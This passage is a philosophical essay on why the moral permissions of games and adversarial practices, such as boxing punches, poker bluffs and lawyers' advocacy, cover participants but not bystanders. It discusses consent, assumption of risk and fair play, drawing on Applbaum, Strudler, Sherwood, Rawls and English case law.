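# Why permissions inside games and adversarial practices cover participants but not outsiders

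## What games and adversarial practices permit, and against whom

The rules of boxing allow boxers to punch each other with the intention of causing pain. Punching a colleague or a stranger that way would be wrong and, nearly everywhere, a crime. Poker and court cases have similar permissions: a poker player may mislead the others at the table when money is at stake, and an advocate may try to defeat a person who deserves to win. Moral philosophers ask where these permissions come from and which people they cover.

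Suppose a boxing match is held outdoors, on a low platform beside a public pavement. If one boxer lands a right hook on his opponent's jaw, the opponent may lose the bout and have a headache for a week, but it would be absurd for him to complain that he had been assaulted.

If the red boxer's hook lands on the referee because he stepped between the boxers at a bad moment, most people would call it a misfortune of the kind that referees accept when they enter the ring. If the red boxer aimed at him, it is a wrong and also a foul. The Government of Ontario's amateur boxing rules and the administrative code published by the Wisconsin Legislature (2017) both list assault on the referee as a foul. An article in The Philosophers' Magazine on cheating in football describes an extreme case in which a team shoots the referee and carries the ball over the goal line, and nobody would say that this team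 had won.

The red boxer might miss, stumble through the ropes and hit a woman in the front row with the same swing. She perhaps accepted some risk of a boxer falling on her by sitting so close to the ring, though surely less risk than the referee did. A man walking home along the pavement accepted none, and may not even know there is a match. If the boxer hits him, he can fairly object that the match has nothing to do with him.

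Permission to hit somebody on purpose covers only the opponent. The amount of accidental harm that people can reasonably be expected to put up with decreases more gradually, from the referee to spectators in the front row to passersby on the pavement.

### Claims, and who can give them up

In the theory of rights, a claim is a right that one person holds against others, such as a right that they not strike or deceive her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* entry, which follows the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918), A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. B owes this duty to A in particular. When the red boxer punches the passer-by on purpose, he fails in a duty he owes to that man, who can therefore complain in a way that the other people on the pavement cannot.

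A waiver is a claim-holder's own act of giving up all or part of a claim. A householder has a claim that his neighbour stay off his property, and he waives it by inviting the neighbour in. Hohfeld called the ability to change what people owe one another a power. The owner of a computer has the power to let a friend use it. She also has what Hohfeld called an immunity, which means that other people cannot waive her claim for her. Parents, however, can permit medical treatment for their young children, and the Stanford entry allows that an owner's immunity may give way to the state, which can take a computer as evidence in a criminal case. Two boxers who agree to fight can waive their own claims, but they have no such authority over the claims of a man on the pavement.

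So a permission always holds towards someone in particular. Healey (2018), in *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action*, says that consent usually produces a directed permission. If X validly consents to Y's doing something, Y ordinarily doesn't wrong X by doing it, but this implies nothing about Y's duties to anyone else. In his example, two surgeons agree to have sex with each other when both should be in the operating theatre saving the life of a patient, Zack. Neither surgeon wrongs the other, but their agreement doesn't stop them from wronging Zack.

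Healey also discusses a smaller case, which could involve a spectator in the front row of a fight. One reason not to punch a man may be that his blood will get on somebody else's shirt. Under Michelle Dempsey's theory of consent, which Healey is examining, this reason does not by itself call for the man's consent, because it has nothing to do with his well-being. It would be odd to ask him, since the shirt is not his.

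Consent is limited to particular acts as well as particular people. *The Scope of Consent* gives the example of a woman who permits B to enter her home, but does not thereby permit C to enter or B to kiss her. Her right remains in place, with a limited exception. In *Conditional Consent*, Chadha describes one way of setting such limits as waiving some claims and keeping others. Boxers do this too, whether or not they think of it in these terms. The Ontario and Wisconsin lists of fouls both forbid a boxer to attack an opponent who is down, or to swing at him straight after the referee has ordered the two to break. The opponent has waived his claim against being punched during the round, but not his claim against being punched while he is getting up off the canvas.

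Kershnar and Kelly (2019), in *Rights and consent in mixed martial arts*, apply this scheme to a rougher sport, in which fighters may kick and choke as well as punch. They treat the fight as an exchange in which each fighter waives claims against the other. They count a waiver as valid if a competent person gives it voluntarily and knows enough about what he is agreeing to. They conclude that consent makes an act permissible "with regard to the consenter". This defends what two fighters do to each other, but harming a spectator would need a separate justification.

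Healey and Kershnar and Kelly disagree about whether an act can be wrong without wronging any particular person. Healey thinks it can, as when the owner of a great painting lets somebody destroy it. Kershnar and Kelly build their argument on the assumption that whoever does wrong wrongs someone. The disagreement matters little here, because a punch always has a particular person as its target.

### Practices, and four ways of standing near one

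In philosophy, the word "practice" has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, used it for any activity defined by a system of rules that sets out offices, roles, moves, penalties and defences. His examples were games, rituals, trials and parliaments. Boxing and poker are practices in this sense, and a market is one in a looser sense. An adversarial practice is one whose rules direct people to work against one another.

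People can stand in four relations to a practice. A participant chose to enter it and can leave. A drawn-in party, such as a defendant or a summoned witness, did not choose the practice, but it acts on her directly. A spectator chose to be near the practice but takes no part. An outsider, or bystander, feels the effects of the practice without having entered it or chosen to be near it.

Boxing has no drawn-in parties, which is one reason it makes an easy first case. The referee is awkward, though. He chose to enter and can leave, so he is a participant by the definition just given, yet nobody may hit him. Rawls's mention of offices and roles helps here. The referee entered the match in a role that does not include being a target, so being a participant does not by itself determine what the others may do to him. The condition about leaving also matters. If the opponent retires from the bout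 between rounds, a punch that would have been fair a minute earlier is now an assault.

### Poker, boxing and the courtroom

A poker player with a worthless hand bets heavily so that the others will think he holds a strong one and fold. He is trying to take their money by giving them a false belief. Someone who sold a car by acting confident about an engine he knew was ruined would be cheating the buyer. In poker, however, the loss falls on the other players, each of whom put up a stake and may bluff in the next hand. The permission covers bets and a straight face, but not marked cards. It also doesn't cover lying about his hand to a cousin he phones for a loan during the game. She isn't playing, and if she lends him money because of the lie, he has defrauded her.

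Boxing permits violence against the opponent. In its summary of *R v Barnes*, a 2004 English case about a football tackle, the London barristers' chambers 5RB says that consent is generally no defence to bodily harm, but that contact sports are an exception on grounds of public policy. Footballers who collide within the rules are therefore mostly safe legally, while two men who agree to injure each other in a car park cannot rely on their agreement in court.

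Games may also harm people other than the opponent. A reader of the website AskPhilosophers asked how agreeing to the rules of a game could remove ordinary moral constraints, so that a footballer may kick the ball hard at the face of someone blocking the goal. Burnham and Marino (2006) both answered that the players consent, and Marino added that a player who did it intending to hurt someone would still be acting immorally. Burnham also argued that if violence in sport makes people readier to accept violence elsewhere, which he thought a question for sociologists and psychologists, then the players would be consenting on behalf of people who never agreed to anything.

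The courtroom is the hardest of the three cases. According to Applbaum's *Ethics for Adversaries* (2000), the rules of an adversary legal system let a lawyer defend a claim even when she knows it is untrue, and help a client even when she knows his cause is unjust. Outside court, someone who tried to persuade a dozen strangers of a falsehood so that a friend could keep money he owed would be a liar and an accomplice. A lawyer's arguments can harm the opposing party, who may have brought the case himself or may be in court only because somebody sued him. They may also make a truthful witness look unreliable or leave jurors with a false belief. Applbaum notes that defence attorneys are not supposed to consider the consequences of setting a dangerous offender free, which the offender's next victim will bear. Nearly everyone whom a poker bluff can hurt is at the table, whereas many of the people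 whom a trial can hurt are drawn-in parties or outsiders.

### The problem of permissible violation

Applbaum's book is about adversarial professions, mainly in law, business and government, and he thinks competitive markets, electoral politics, advertising and some journalism need the same defence. He calls the general difficulty the "problem of permissible violation". Violence, deception and coercion are ordinarily wrong, but people in adversary roles say that these acts become permissible, sometimes even obligatory, when the rules of the role allow or require them. Those rules are conventions that people made up and could have made differently, so the problem is to explain how they could change what one person owes to another.

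He separates this from the neighbouring problem of "restricted reasons", which is how a partisan can be justified in ignoring considerations that would matter to anyone else. A lawyer who thinks only about her client's interests raises that problem. If she then ruins an honest witness's reputation, she has done something to a person, and that needs its own justification.

Applbaum illustrates the problem with two imaginary countries. In Badland, everyone pursues his own advantage without scruple, and Bully dumps toxic waste near Cutthroat's backyard. In Roland, people have the same conflicts, but each acts as a faithful trustee for somebody else. Arista lobbies the legislature for a law that will let her client Bono dispose of his poisons quickly despite the risk to Comity's health, and she believes it would be wrong to seek anything less favourable to him. The people of Roland are proud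 of their virtue, but it is hard to see how Comity is any better off under their system.

Giving her word does not help Arista. Applbaum argues that a promise to wrong another person has no moral force, whether the one who makes it is a contract killer or a contract liar. As with the two boxers and the man on the pavement, an agreement between two people can change what they owe each other but not what they owe a third person.

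Arthur Applbaum's general thesis is that institutions and the roles they create "ordinarily cannot mint moral permissions" to do what would otherwise be wrong. He accepts that violating a person is sometimes permissible, and he finds one of the usual defences promising under strict conditions, but he thinks the adversary professions typically fail to meet those conditions. Almost everyone accepts that bluffing in poker and jabbing in boxing are permissible. The dispute is over which feature of these games makes those acts permissible, and whether the professions share it.

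Applbaum acknowledges that how serious the problem looks depends partly on one's moral theory. He writes as a contractualist, for whom an act that burdens people is justified if there are reasons for it that each of them, if reasonable, would accept. A consequentialist, who judges by the overall balance of good and bad results, would have no deep objection to an adversary profession whose benefits matched its burdens. For the consequentialist, the passer-by's broken nose is one harm among others, and whose nose it was is fundamentally of little importance.

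There are five main accounts of where the permissions might come from. On the consent account, participants create the permissions by waiving some of their claims when they enter. A second account traces them to the rules of the practice or to fair play, the principle that people who willingly benefit from a cooperative scheme owe its members compliance with its rules. Tosi's *Rethinking the Principle of Fair Play* compares this principle with consent. The benefit account holds that a practice may allow harm to some people because it leaves people in general, outsiders included, better off. The risk account holds that people may expose others to certain dangers without asking them, for instance where everyone imposes about as much danger as he faces, as drivers do. On the authorisation account, a body with legitimate authority can make an activity permissible for everyone it governs. Tosi's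 *A Fair Play Account of Legitimate Political Authority* tries to derive that kind of authority from fair play.

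## The view that consent gives the permission

Most people, if asked why boxers may hit each other, would say that both of them agreed to it. The consent account starts from this answer. Leaving aside self-defence, in which an attacker loses his protection by attacking, the argument runs like this:

1. A person has a claim against being punched. If he waives it, the punch does not wrong him, and if he does not waive it, the punch does.
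2. Ordinarily, only the holder of a claim can waive it.
3. A boxer who enters a bout waives his claim against his opponent's punches, within the rules and for as long as the bout lasts.
4. So his opponent's fair punches do not wrong him.
5. The man on the pavement has entered nothing and waived nothing, and by step 2 the boxers cannot waive his claim for him.
6. So a boxer who punches him wrongs him just as much as if there were no match.

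On this account, the person who will be hit has the final say on whether anyone may hit him, which distinguishes the opponent from the passer-by without any extra assumption. The account also handles awkward cases well. A boxer who retires between rounds withdraws his waiver, and a referee never gave one that covered deliberate punches. Defenders of rival accounts mostly object to the second half of step 1, because they hold that a claim nobody has waived can still give way to something else, such as a practice's benefit to everybody. Someone could therefore accept the argument as far as step 4 and reject step 6.

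A waiver counts only if it is voluntary, informed, and covers the act in question. A boxer whose promoter has threatened his family does not fight voluntarily. A boxer who doesn't know that his opponent has taken the padding out of his gloves is not informed about what he is agreeing to. And a boxer who agrees to ten rounds of punches has not consented to a bite on the ear.

Boxers seldom announce that they waive a claim. They waive it by getting into the ring, and philosophers call this tacit consent. Strudler (2023), in *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, points out that someone who orders from a menu tacitly agrees to pay, and that a man who waves a visitor into his office tacitly permits him to enter. He borrows a subtler example from the philosopher Quill Kukla, in which two old friends hug consensually though neither does anything that an observer could single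 out as giving consent. Tacit consent to being governed is far more controversial, but the boxing case doesn't depend on it.

### Business as a game of poker

In a 1968 *Harvard Business Review* essay, Albert Carr tried to extend the permission to bluff from poker to business. In passages Lee quotes in *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*, Carr wrote that a poker player may rightly bluff a friend out of the rewards of a good hand, and that nobody thinks the worse of poker for it. He argued that nobody should think the worse of business either, because it has "the impersonal character of a game", with its own strategy and ethics. According to Sherwood, in *A Lie Is a Lie*, Carr held that managers are morally bound only to obey the law.

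Carr wrote about what people expect and about the special ethics of games. Later writers turned his defence into an argument from consent: business negotiation has rules, the rules allow bluffing, and whoever chooses to negotiate accepts the rules. Most of this literature concerns lies about a reservation price, which is the worst price a buyer or seller would accept. For example, a seller who would take £8,000 for a van but swears she can't go below £10,000 is lying about her reservation price.

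Many people have read the essay, but few have defended it. In 1997, Koehn criticized its analogy between poker and business. The argument is only as strong as the likeness between the two, and they differ in ways that matter for consent. Sherwood cites Koehn, among others, on two of these differences. Many people who negotiate have not agreed to be deceived, and negotiations affect people who took no part in them.

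*Of Dice and Men* objects instead that Carr conflated games in general with poker in particular. Not all games involve bluffing. A sprinter, for example, has nothing to bluff about, so even if business were a game, it might not be one in which players bluff. The article also discusses an earlier critic, Norman Gillespie, who saw business as part of a wider ethical life whose rules should be open to change by the people living under them. Poker players can agree on house rules before the first deal, but the customers and employees of a large company rarely get to do anything comparable.

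One of Sherwood's examples shows both differences. Zach sells packaging machines to pharmaceutical firms. Nobody has asked about his latest model, and his boss would almost give one away to get it tested. When a regular customer named Abe asks for a discount, Zach tells him that other customers are very interested and that his boss will not permit discounting. An hour later, over a beer, they settle on 20 per cent off. If Zach's lies raised the price, Abe's firm has lost money, and its medicines will probably cost patients and public health systems more. Poker players mostly form what Sherwood calls a closed circle, since usually only the people at the table stand to lose much, but he thinks business negotiators almost never do.

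He adds that most theories of consent require agreement from everyone whom an act could harm. Taken literally, that requirement is too strong. A rival manufacturer loses a sale when Abe buys Zach's machine, and would lose it even if Zach had been perfectly honest, but nobody thinks Zach needed the rival's permission. An outsider's consent is needed only if she has a claim to waive. The consent account explains how claims end, and it assumes some list of the claims people start with. People certainly have a claim against being punched, but it is much less clear that patients have a claim against paying slightly more because two firms struck a bad bargain.

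### Can anyone consent to a lie?

Sherwood argued in 2021 that the consent defence of lying fails even for the negotiators themselves. He defines a lie as an assertion that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to deceive and disadvantage someone. Suppose negotiators have a tacit agreement that they may lie. Stating a tacit agreement openly should not change it. In Strudler's example, a restaurant owner who has lost money to dishonest customers asks a diner to sign a promise to pay. The request is odd, but the dinner goes ahead as before.

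However, if Zach said aloud that he and Abe had agreed to lie, he would have to tell Abe that other customers may or may not be interested and that his boss may or may not forbid discounts. Abe would learn nothing from this. A lie helps Zach only if Abe at least partly believes it, and Abe wouldn't believe it if they had openly agreed to lie. Sherwood concludes that Zach cannot be relying on any such agreement.

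In his view, limiting the agreement to certain topics does not help. A used-car salesman might say that he would never lie about the brakes, but that everybody understands he may lie about the air conditioning. He and the customer can then usefully discuss the brakes, but they have no reason to discuss the air conditioning.

Followers of Kant have a tighter version of the argument, which Strudler reconstructs from work by Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard in the 1980s. Consent has to be informed. Suppose a woman can find out whether it is raining only by asking a man who wants her permission to lie about it. If he tells her enough to make her consent informed, she learns whether it is raining, and he can no longer deceive her. If he merely asks whether he may lie about the rain, she will disregard whatever he says next. Either way the lie cannot succeed, and since nobody can consent to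 something impossible, she cannot consent to being deceived.

Strudler answers with a parlour game called Liar, Liar. Players must tell false stories about their own lives, and they score points when the others believe them. Anyone who understands the rules knows that by joining she invites the others to lie to her. It would make no sense for a player to complain halfway through that he had never agreed to this. People play the game and fool each other, so consent to lies cannot be self-defeating in general.

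He thinks the Kantian argument covers only a lie about one identified proposition, such as whether it is raining. A woman can agree to let a man tell her one lie among many true statements in the next five minutes. She then knows that a lie is coming but not which statement it is, so he can still deceive her.

The same is true in poker. Suppose a player has a strong hand half the time, always bets on it, and bluffs on one weak hand in three. In twelve deals he will bet on six strong hands and two weak ones, so three out of four of his bets mean a strong hand. His opponents know that he bluffs and have agreed to it, but they can still learn something from his bets, which is why a bluff can work. If he bet on all twelve hands, they would learn nothing about his cards from his bets. Sherwood's argument applies only to unlimited permission to lie, as in this last case, and not to permission to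 lie sometimes.

People can probably consent to being lied to, and whether they have done so in a particular setting is a question of fact. Sherwood could reply that a poker player loses money if a bet goes wrong, whereas Zach loses nothing by his remark about his boss. Sherwood compares such remarks to company statements about social responsibility, which cynical readers learn to ignore because nobody checks them. But Liar, Liar consists entirely of cheap talk, and its players still fool one another.

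The two authors agree on that question. Strudler sees no sign that business people want others to lie to them, or that they try to communicate permission to do so. The consent account justifies the poker player's bluff but gives Zach no defence.

### Expecting, joining and agreeing

Carr's defenders could reply that every experienced negotiator expects lies, but Applbaum warns that people easily confuse expectation with consent. A political candidate may expect her opponent to slander her, and voters may expect both of them to deceive. These expectations could be accurate and still justify very little, because expecting a wrong does not give anyone permission to commit it.

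Sherwood borrows an example from the philosopher Gil Hersch, in which a commuter who has to live in a high-crime neighbourhood knows that somebody may mug him there but has not consented to it. Sherwood also quotes Thomas Carson, who has defended some negotiating lies. Carson imagines a naive adolescent buying a used car and says that he no more consents to the dealer's lies than the boy does. Carson presumably expects the lies and the boy may not, but this makes no difference to what Carson has agreed to.

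It is reasonable to expect deception in negotiation. Sherwood describes an experiment in which Karl Aquino and Thomas Becker had 96 MBA students play a car maker buying a component that the students knew would be obsolete in three years. When the supplier's side asked directly how long the contract was likely to last, 2 per cent told the truth, 43 per cent concealed it and 55 per cent lied. A supplier who had read these figures would be foolish to take a buyer's word, but he would not have agreed to anything by reading them.

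Cruel customs show most clearly the problem with treating custom as consent. Randall (2020), in *The Justification for Harm and Intelligence Ethics*, discusses the suggestion that spies, and perhaps heads of state, implicitly consent to deception and blackmail by taking part in the "game" of intelligence, much as footballers consent to tackles. He objects that torture was part of the game of court intrigue in sixteenth-century England. It is hard to believe that courtiers consented to torture just by coming to court.

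Joining a practice is better evidence of consent than expecting what happens in it, but only when staying out is a real option. Sherwood concedes that a tourist who haggles in a bazaar, where almost everyone knows that the sellers exaggerate, may be giving a kind of consent. She can walk away without buying a carpet. A family that needs a home cannot walk away from the housing market so easily, and a manager whose job includes negotiating contracts can't very well refuse to negotiate.

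Someone who freely joins an activity may not consent to everything that goes on in it. In Strudler's example, someone desperate for a lift asks Marcello to drive her, knowing he sometimes drives drunk and hoping he is sober this time. He is drunk, crashes, and injures her. Although she agreed to the ride, she can still complain that he drove drunk. Strudler thinks car dealers' lies are similar. A person who hates some feature of an activity, and puts up with it only because the activity is worthwhile and the feature is hard to avoid, need not be consenting to that feature.

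This can't be quite right, since many boxers must hate being hit on the head but consent to it for money or glory. The difference seems to be that nobody can box without throwing punches, whereas Marcello could have driven sober and a dealer can sell a car without lying about her lowest price. Strudler himself calls lying "constitutive" of Liar, Liar, meaning that the game would not exist without it. Consent to an activity plausibly covers what makes it that activity, but anything people merely tend to do during it requires some further sign that the person agreed.

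English judges have reasoned in a similar way about rugby. Fafinski's *Consent and the Rules of the Game* describes the case of Smoldon, a front-row forward who broke his neck when a scrum collapsed and sued the referee for failing to enforce the rules. The Court of Appeal accepted that he had consented to the ordinary incidents of the game, but not to a breach of duty by the referee, whose job was to apply rules that existed partly to protect players.

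### The player who wears a sign

Applbaum devised a case that is harder for the consent account to handle. According to Strudler, Applbaum imagines a man who joins a game of American football, in which players may tackle one another, wearing a sign on his shirt saying he does not consent to being tackled. Applbaum declined to say whether the man consents anyway. Strudler thinks he plainly does not, because his behaviour is at best equivocal and equivocal consent does not count as consent.

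In Strudler's own version, a man he calls Puritanical Paolo watches a poker game with disgust because the players lie to each other. He decides to show them that honesty pays, and announces that lying is wrong, that they should not lie to him and that he does not consent to it. The players laugh, and he sits down and plays. It seems acceptable for the others to bluff him, just as it seems acceptable to tackle the man with the sign.

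If only Paolo's consent can give the other players permission to bluff him, and he has refused it, then bluffing him wrongs him. A defender of the consent account could accept this. The other players are free to send him away, and if they deal him in after what he has said, perhaps they should play on his terms. This seems a little unfair to them, since they were there first and showed him what to expect by laughing.

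The defender could instead say that what Paolo does outweighs what he says. A diner who declares that he doesn't agree to pay and then orders the lobster still owes for the lobster. But if other people may treat sitting down as consent whatever the person says, then he is bound by a convention about what sitting down means rather than by his own will. Strudler holds that a person consents only if he intends to convey that he does. Larry Alexander, Heidi Hurd and Peter Westen deny that consent requires communication, but their view does not obviously help the defender either, because Paolo refuses inwardly as well as out loud.

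### Assuming a risk

Strudler concludes that the permission to bluff Paolo must come from something other than consent, and he proposes assumption of risk. On his account, a person assumes a risk when she knowingly and voluntarily exposes herself to it and it is fair to impose it on her. If the harm then occurs, she is presumed to have no reasonable complaint, even though she never consented. Paolo has no complaint because he chose to play knowing that the others would lie, and it would be unfair to expect them to change their game to suit him.

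Unlike consent, assumption of risk can be private. A trespasser who sees a landowner's sign warning of dangerous animals and sneaks in for fun may have assumed the risk of an attack without communicating anything to anyone.

Fairness is a separate requirement because people sometimes run risks that others should have removed. Strudler describes a factory worker, Ida, who injures herself after knowingly disabling a safety device on a dangerous machine. If the device was easy to defeat and the company could have fitted a better one, she has not assumed the risk. In *Vanskike v. ACF Industries* (1981), an American court allowed a worker in a similar position to recover damages. If the company had gone to great lengths to make the machine safe and Ida got round the device only by extraordinary cunning, she would have to bear the injury herself. Strudler takes the fairness condition from the legal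 theorist Avihay Dorfman and admits that he can't say exactly how safe is safe enough.

Lawyers have been suspicious of the doctrine, partly because it looked like a way for companies to shift the cost of accidents onto workers and consumers. Strudler reports that perhaps most scholars and judges would now replace it with ideas such as comparative negligence, under which courts divide the loss according to each side's fault. Dorfman's fairness condition is meant to answer this suspicion, because under it a worker's choice alone doesn't settle who should pay.

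Strudler uses assumption of risk to defend only lies about reservation prices. A buyer and a seller each need some idea of the other's limit to reach a deal, but whoever reveals their own limit first is open to exploitation. If both may mislead, both have some protection, and the truth can come out slowly through hints and concessions. The burden and the benefit fall on both sides alike. A customer who doesn't know that sellers do this hasn't knowingly exposed himself to the risk, so the defence does not cover lying to him. It also does not cover lies about the goods, which can make a fair deal impossible.

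Strudler's main example comes from his own life. In Madrid he asked a taxi driver to move about ten boxes from his hotel, and the driver said there were far too many for the car. Strudler believed him and gave up, and the driver was furious that Strudler had not tried to bargain. Strudler interprets the lie as a signal that the trip would be expensive.

In *An Unreasonable Assumption*, Sherwood (2025) disputes both the usefulness of such signals and the argument from assumption of risk. The taxi story is odd support for the signalling view, since the driver lost his fare and Strudler had to rent a car. The driver also lied about what would fit in the car, which is a fact and not a price, so it may be difficult in practice to limit the permitted lies to those about reservation prices. Sherwood's earlier point about homes and jobs also counts against the argument from assumption of risk, because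 someone who can't avoid negotiating does not expose herself to the lies voluntarily.

Assumption of risk extends a little beyond participants, to people such as the trespasser among the beasts and a woman in the front row at a boxing match. She never agreed that a boxer might fall on her, but she knew it could happen and chose the seat. If the organisers have taken sensible precautions, it seems fair that she should put up with the odd bruise, though when she could sue is a separate matter for the courts.

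If the man on the pavement doesn't know that there is a match, he has not knowingly exposed himself to anything. But suppose he knows that it takes place every Thursday beside his usual route home, has seen a boxer come through the ropes before, and could take another street. Even if his walking past counts as voluntary, the organisers still have to show that it is fair to impose the risk on him, and, like the factory that could have fitted a better safety device, they could easily have put the platform twenty yards further back. Paolo wanted to join other people's game and have them alter it for him, whereas the walker is only asking the boxers to keep their game off the pavement.

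Abe's customers are in an even worse position. A patient who pays more for her medicine because of Zach's lies doesn't know that the negotiation took place, and she can hardly avoid its effects by going without the medicine.

The commuter in the high-crime neighbourhood knows about the muggers, and perhaps he chose the area because the rents were low, but he still has every right to complain if somebody mugs him. Strudler's account can explain why only through its requirement that the risk be a fair one to impose, since mugging is unfair whatever the commuter knew. So we have to judge fairness first, and on grounds other than the victim's choice. In the poker case, those grounds are the game the other players already had going and the benefits each of them draws from it, neither of which is a fact about what Paolo chose.

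### Claims that survive consent

According to steps 1 to 4 of the argument, two adults who freely agree to injure each other do not wrong each other. English law is less permissive. Boxing is lawful in England and prize-fighting is not, although Fafinski sees little difference between them because the fighters in both mean to hurt each other. The authority for the ban is *R v Coney* (1882). One traditional objection to prize-fights was that they threatened the public peace, and the fighters' consent does not address that threat to people outside the ring.

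In *R v Brown* (1993) the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, upheld the convictions of a group of men who had injured one another in consensual sado-masochistic acts. The court ruled that their consent was no defence and explained that the exception for contact sports rests on public policy.

Lord Mustill, who dissented in *Brown*, gave an account of contact sports that Fafinski finds illuminating. A rugby player agrees to tackles, which would otherwise be painful batteries. He also assumes the risk that a tackle will have unintended effects, even very serious ones, but he does not agree to anyone inflicting such an injury on purpose. Mustill's distinction between agreeing to the tackle and assuming the risk of an accident is close to the one that Strudler later drew.

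*R v Barnes* (2004) concerned when an injury caused during a football match is a crime. Barnes had seriously injured an opponent's ankle and leg with a tackle in an amateur match. The prosecution called the tackle late, unnecessary and reckless, while Barnes maintained that it was a fair sliding tackle. The trial judge told the jury to ask whether the injury came from something "not done by way of legitimate sport", but did not explain what legitimate sport was, and the jury convicted him. The Court of Appeal found the direction inadequate and overturned the conviction.

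Fafinski also sets out the court's guidance. Prosecutors should leave most incidents to the sport's own disciplinary bodies and act only when the conduct is grave enough to count as criminal. A tackle within the rules is very unlikely to be a crime. A tackle outside the rules may not be a crime either, even if it earns a sending-off, because players break rules in the heat of the moment. The further an act is from play, in time or distance, the more likely it is to be criminal. An earlier case, *R v Billinghurst* (1978), established that players do not consent to deliberate violence off the ball. Fafinski complains that none of this amounts to a clear test, so the outcome depends a good deal on prosecutors and juries, who may see the same tackle very differently.

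In the Canadian ice hockey case *R v Ciccarelli*, a professional player hit an opponent on the head three times with his stick. The court held that blows carrying so high a risk of injury go beyond what players commonly consent to, or what they are legally able to consent to. Only the first reason fits the consent account, on which the victim had not waived his claim against such blows. If players are unable to consent to such blows, they cannot give up their claim against them, and step 1 is false for injuries of that severity.

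Limits of this kind only take permissions away, so they do not reduce outsiders' protection. But they count against the idea that consent alone explains even the participants' permissions. Courts accept consent as a defence to bodily harm in sport only where the contest is organised, has rules and comes under a recognised governing body. Two prize-fighters may be as willing as two licensed boxers, and may hurt each other no more, so something other than their willingness must make the licensed bout lawful.

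## The view that the rules or fair play give the permission

Perhaps violence is permitted in a licensed bout but not in a car park brawl because only the bout has rules. Lawyers often defend themselves in the same way. A barrister accused of deceiving a jury may answer that she was not deceiving anyone but representing her client, which is a different act with its own standards, and that anyone who calls it lying misunderstands what a trial is.

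Applbaum calls this the argument of redescription. Anyone who accepts it can dismiss his question of how a role can permit acts that would otherwise be wrong, because on this view the acts don't exist outside the role.

### Acts that exist only inside a practice

The idea owes much to the 1955 essay in which Rawls gave the word "practice" its technical meaning. People can throw a ball, run, or swing a piece of wood outside a game, but they can steal a base or strike out only in baseball, because only the rules make a slide into a bag a stolen base. If a batter asks for four strikes because that would be best on the whole today, people will assume he is joking. If somebody challenges a player's move, the player can only point to the rules that define it.

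A lawyer could appeal to this. If citing the rules is the only possible defence of a move, and the rules allow the move, then the defence seems complete.

Rawls did not draw that conclusion. He was defending utilitarianism against the complaint that it would allow officials to hang an innocent man whenever this did enough good, or allow people to break promises for a slightly better result. He replied by separating two questions. If a boy asks his father why J went to jail yesterday, the father will say that J robbed a bank and that a court found him guilty. If the boy asks why people put each other in jail at all, the father has to talk about protecting the public. Citing the rules answers only the first question.

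Rawls also invented an institution called "telishment", under which senior officials may convict a man they know to be innocent when there is a wave of similar crimes and they think it would help. A judge who telished someone could show that he had followed the rules exactly. Rawls thought the institution indefensible anyway, since nobody would know whether a convict was guilty, or when they might be convicted themselves. He ended by saying it is "entirely wrong" to think that people are justified so long as they follow the practices of their society. In a final footnote, he added that practices probably define relatively few of the acts in moral life.

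### The older description of the act

In *Are Lawyers Liars?*, Applbaum (1998) argues against defending an act by redescribing it. He had earlier suggested that lawyers are serial liars because they repeatedly try to make people believe things the lawyers think are false. Some lawyers replied indignantly that he had misdescribed their work, and he answers that they are the ones misdescribing it. An act can have several true descriptions, and adding one does not make the others false. A company may say that it merely failed to perform a contract, but it has also broken a promise.

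The baseball example helps him. People can throw and run without a game, and they can also hit a man on the jaw without one. Likewise, only a card player can bet on a worthless hand, but anyone can give another person a false belief to get his money.

On Sherwood's definition a bluff is not a lie, because a lie is an assertion and a bet asserts nothing. But a bluff is still a deception. In a footnote, Applbaum sets aside false beliefs produced in art, amusement or play, provided they do not influence anyone's will. This exception covers a conjuror's tricks but not a poker player's bluff, which is meant to make an opponent fold. Bluffing therefore needs a justification beyond the fact that it is not a lie.

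Some readers told Applbaum that lying was a bad example, because the American Bar Association's Model Rules forbid lawyers to engage in dishonesty, fraud or deceit. He replied that the rules narrow what these words mean. Under an official comment, a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement are not ordinarily a matter of "material fact", so a lawyer may lie about her client's reservation price without making a false statement in the sense that the rules forbid. Applbaum asks why anyone bothers to make such remarks if nobody takes them as statements of fact.

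The definitions also matter to people outside the case. On Applbaum's reading of the Model Rules as they stood in 1998, a lawyer apparently had to keep silent even if her silence allowed a client to commit financial fraud. Investors would lose their money even if she called her silence confidentiality.

He also mentions the much older Florentine strappado, in which torturers hoisted a prisoner until his arms nearly came out of their sockets. The torturers followed rules, and Machiavelli, who underwent it six times, implies in his prison sonnets that a victim could protest if they hoisted him too high. Nobody would say that because of these rules he was not tortured, or that he had less to complain about than if he had suffered equally severe pain inflicted without rules.

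According to an article on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars recommend one another's work, the first generation of philosophers to write about legal ethics mostly agreed with Applbaum that lawyers had to justify what they did in ordinary moral terms, whatever their professional rules allowed.

The man on the pavement shows the problem with the redescriber's argument most clearly. Suppose the red boxer punches him on purpose and says it wasn't an assault because a right hook is a move in boxing. The redescriber will probably reply that only a punch thrown at the opponent is a move. But if the promoters rewrote the rules so that a clean hit on a passer-by scored two points, the punch would be as much a move in the game as a stolen base is in baseball. If defining an act as a move were enough to permit it, the boxer would then have done nothing wrong.

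The redescriber could still object that a game's rules apply only to people who have taken it up. That seems right, but it is a different argument. It bases the permission on the fact that the opponent, unlike the passer-by, took up the game, so whether the punch has a special name no longer matters.

### From the rules to fairness

Applbaum separates two claims that people confuse: that the rules of the game of politics permit a candidate to slander her opponent, and that fairness to the players morally permits her to do so. He thinks the first may be true but justifies little, and that the second would justify a lot if it were true but is false in the case of slander.

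But he doesn't think it is false everywhere. He thinks the most promising defence of some deceptive, coercive and even violent practices is the principle of fair play, which philosophers normally use for a different purpose.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated the principle of fair play in 1955, and Rawls later adopted it. The principle is that when people restrict their own freedom by following the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right that those who benefit from their restraint should restrict themselves in the same way. Tosi illustrates it with a town whose railway has ticket machines but no barriers or inspectors. A man who boards without buying a ticket uses a railway that other passengers pay for, so he owes them the fare.

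Tosi lists five conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for such an obligation:

1. The scheme has rules that set out each person's part.
2. It is reasonably just and fair.
3. The person has voluntarily accepted something from it.
4. What he accepted is a benefit.
5. Taking part costs the members something, or at least restricts their freedom.

Hart's version differs over the third, since he required only that the person receive the benefit.

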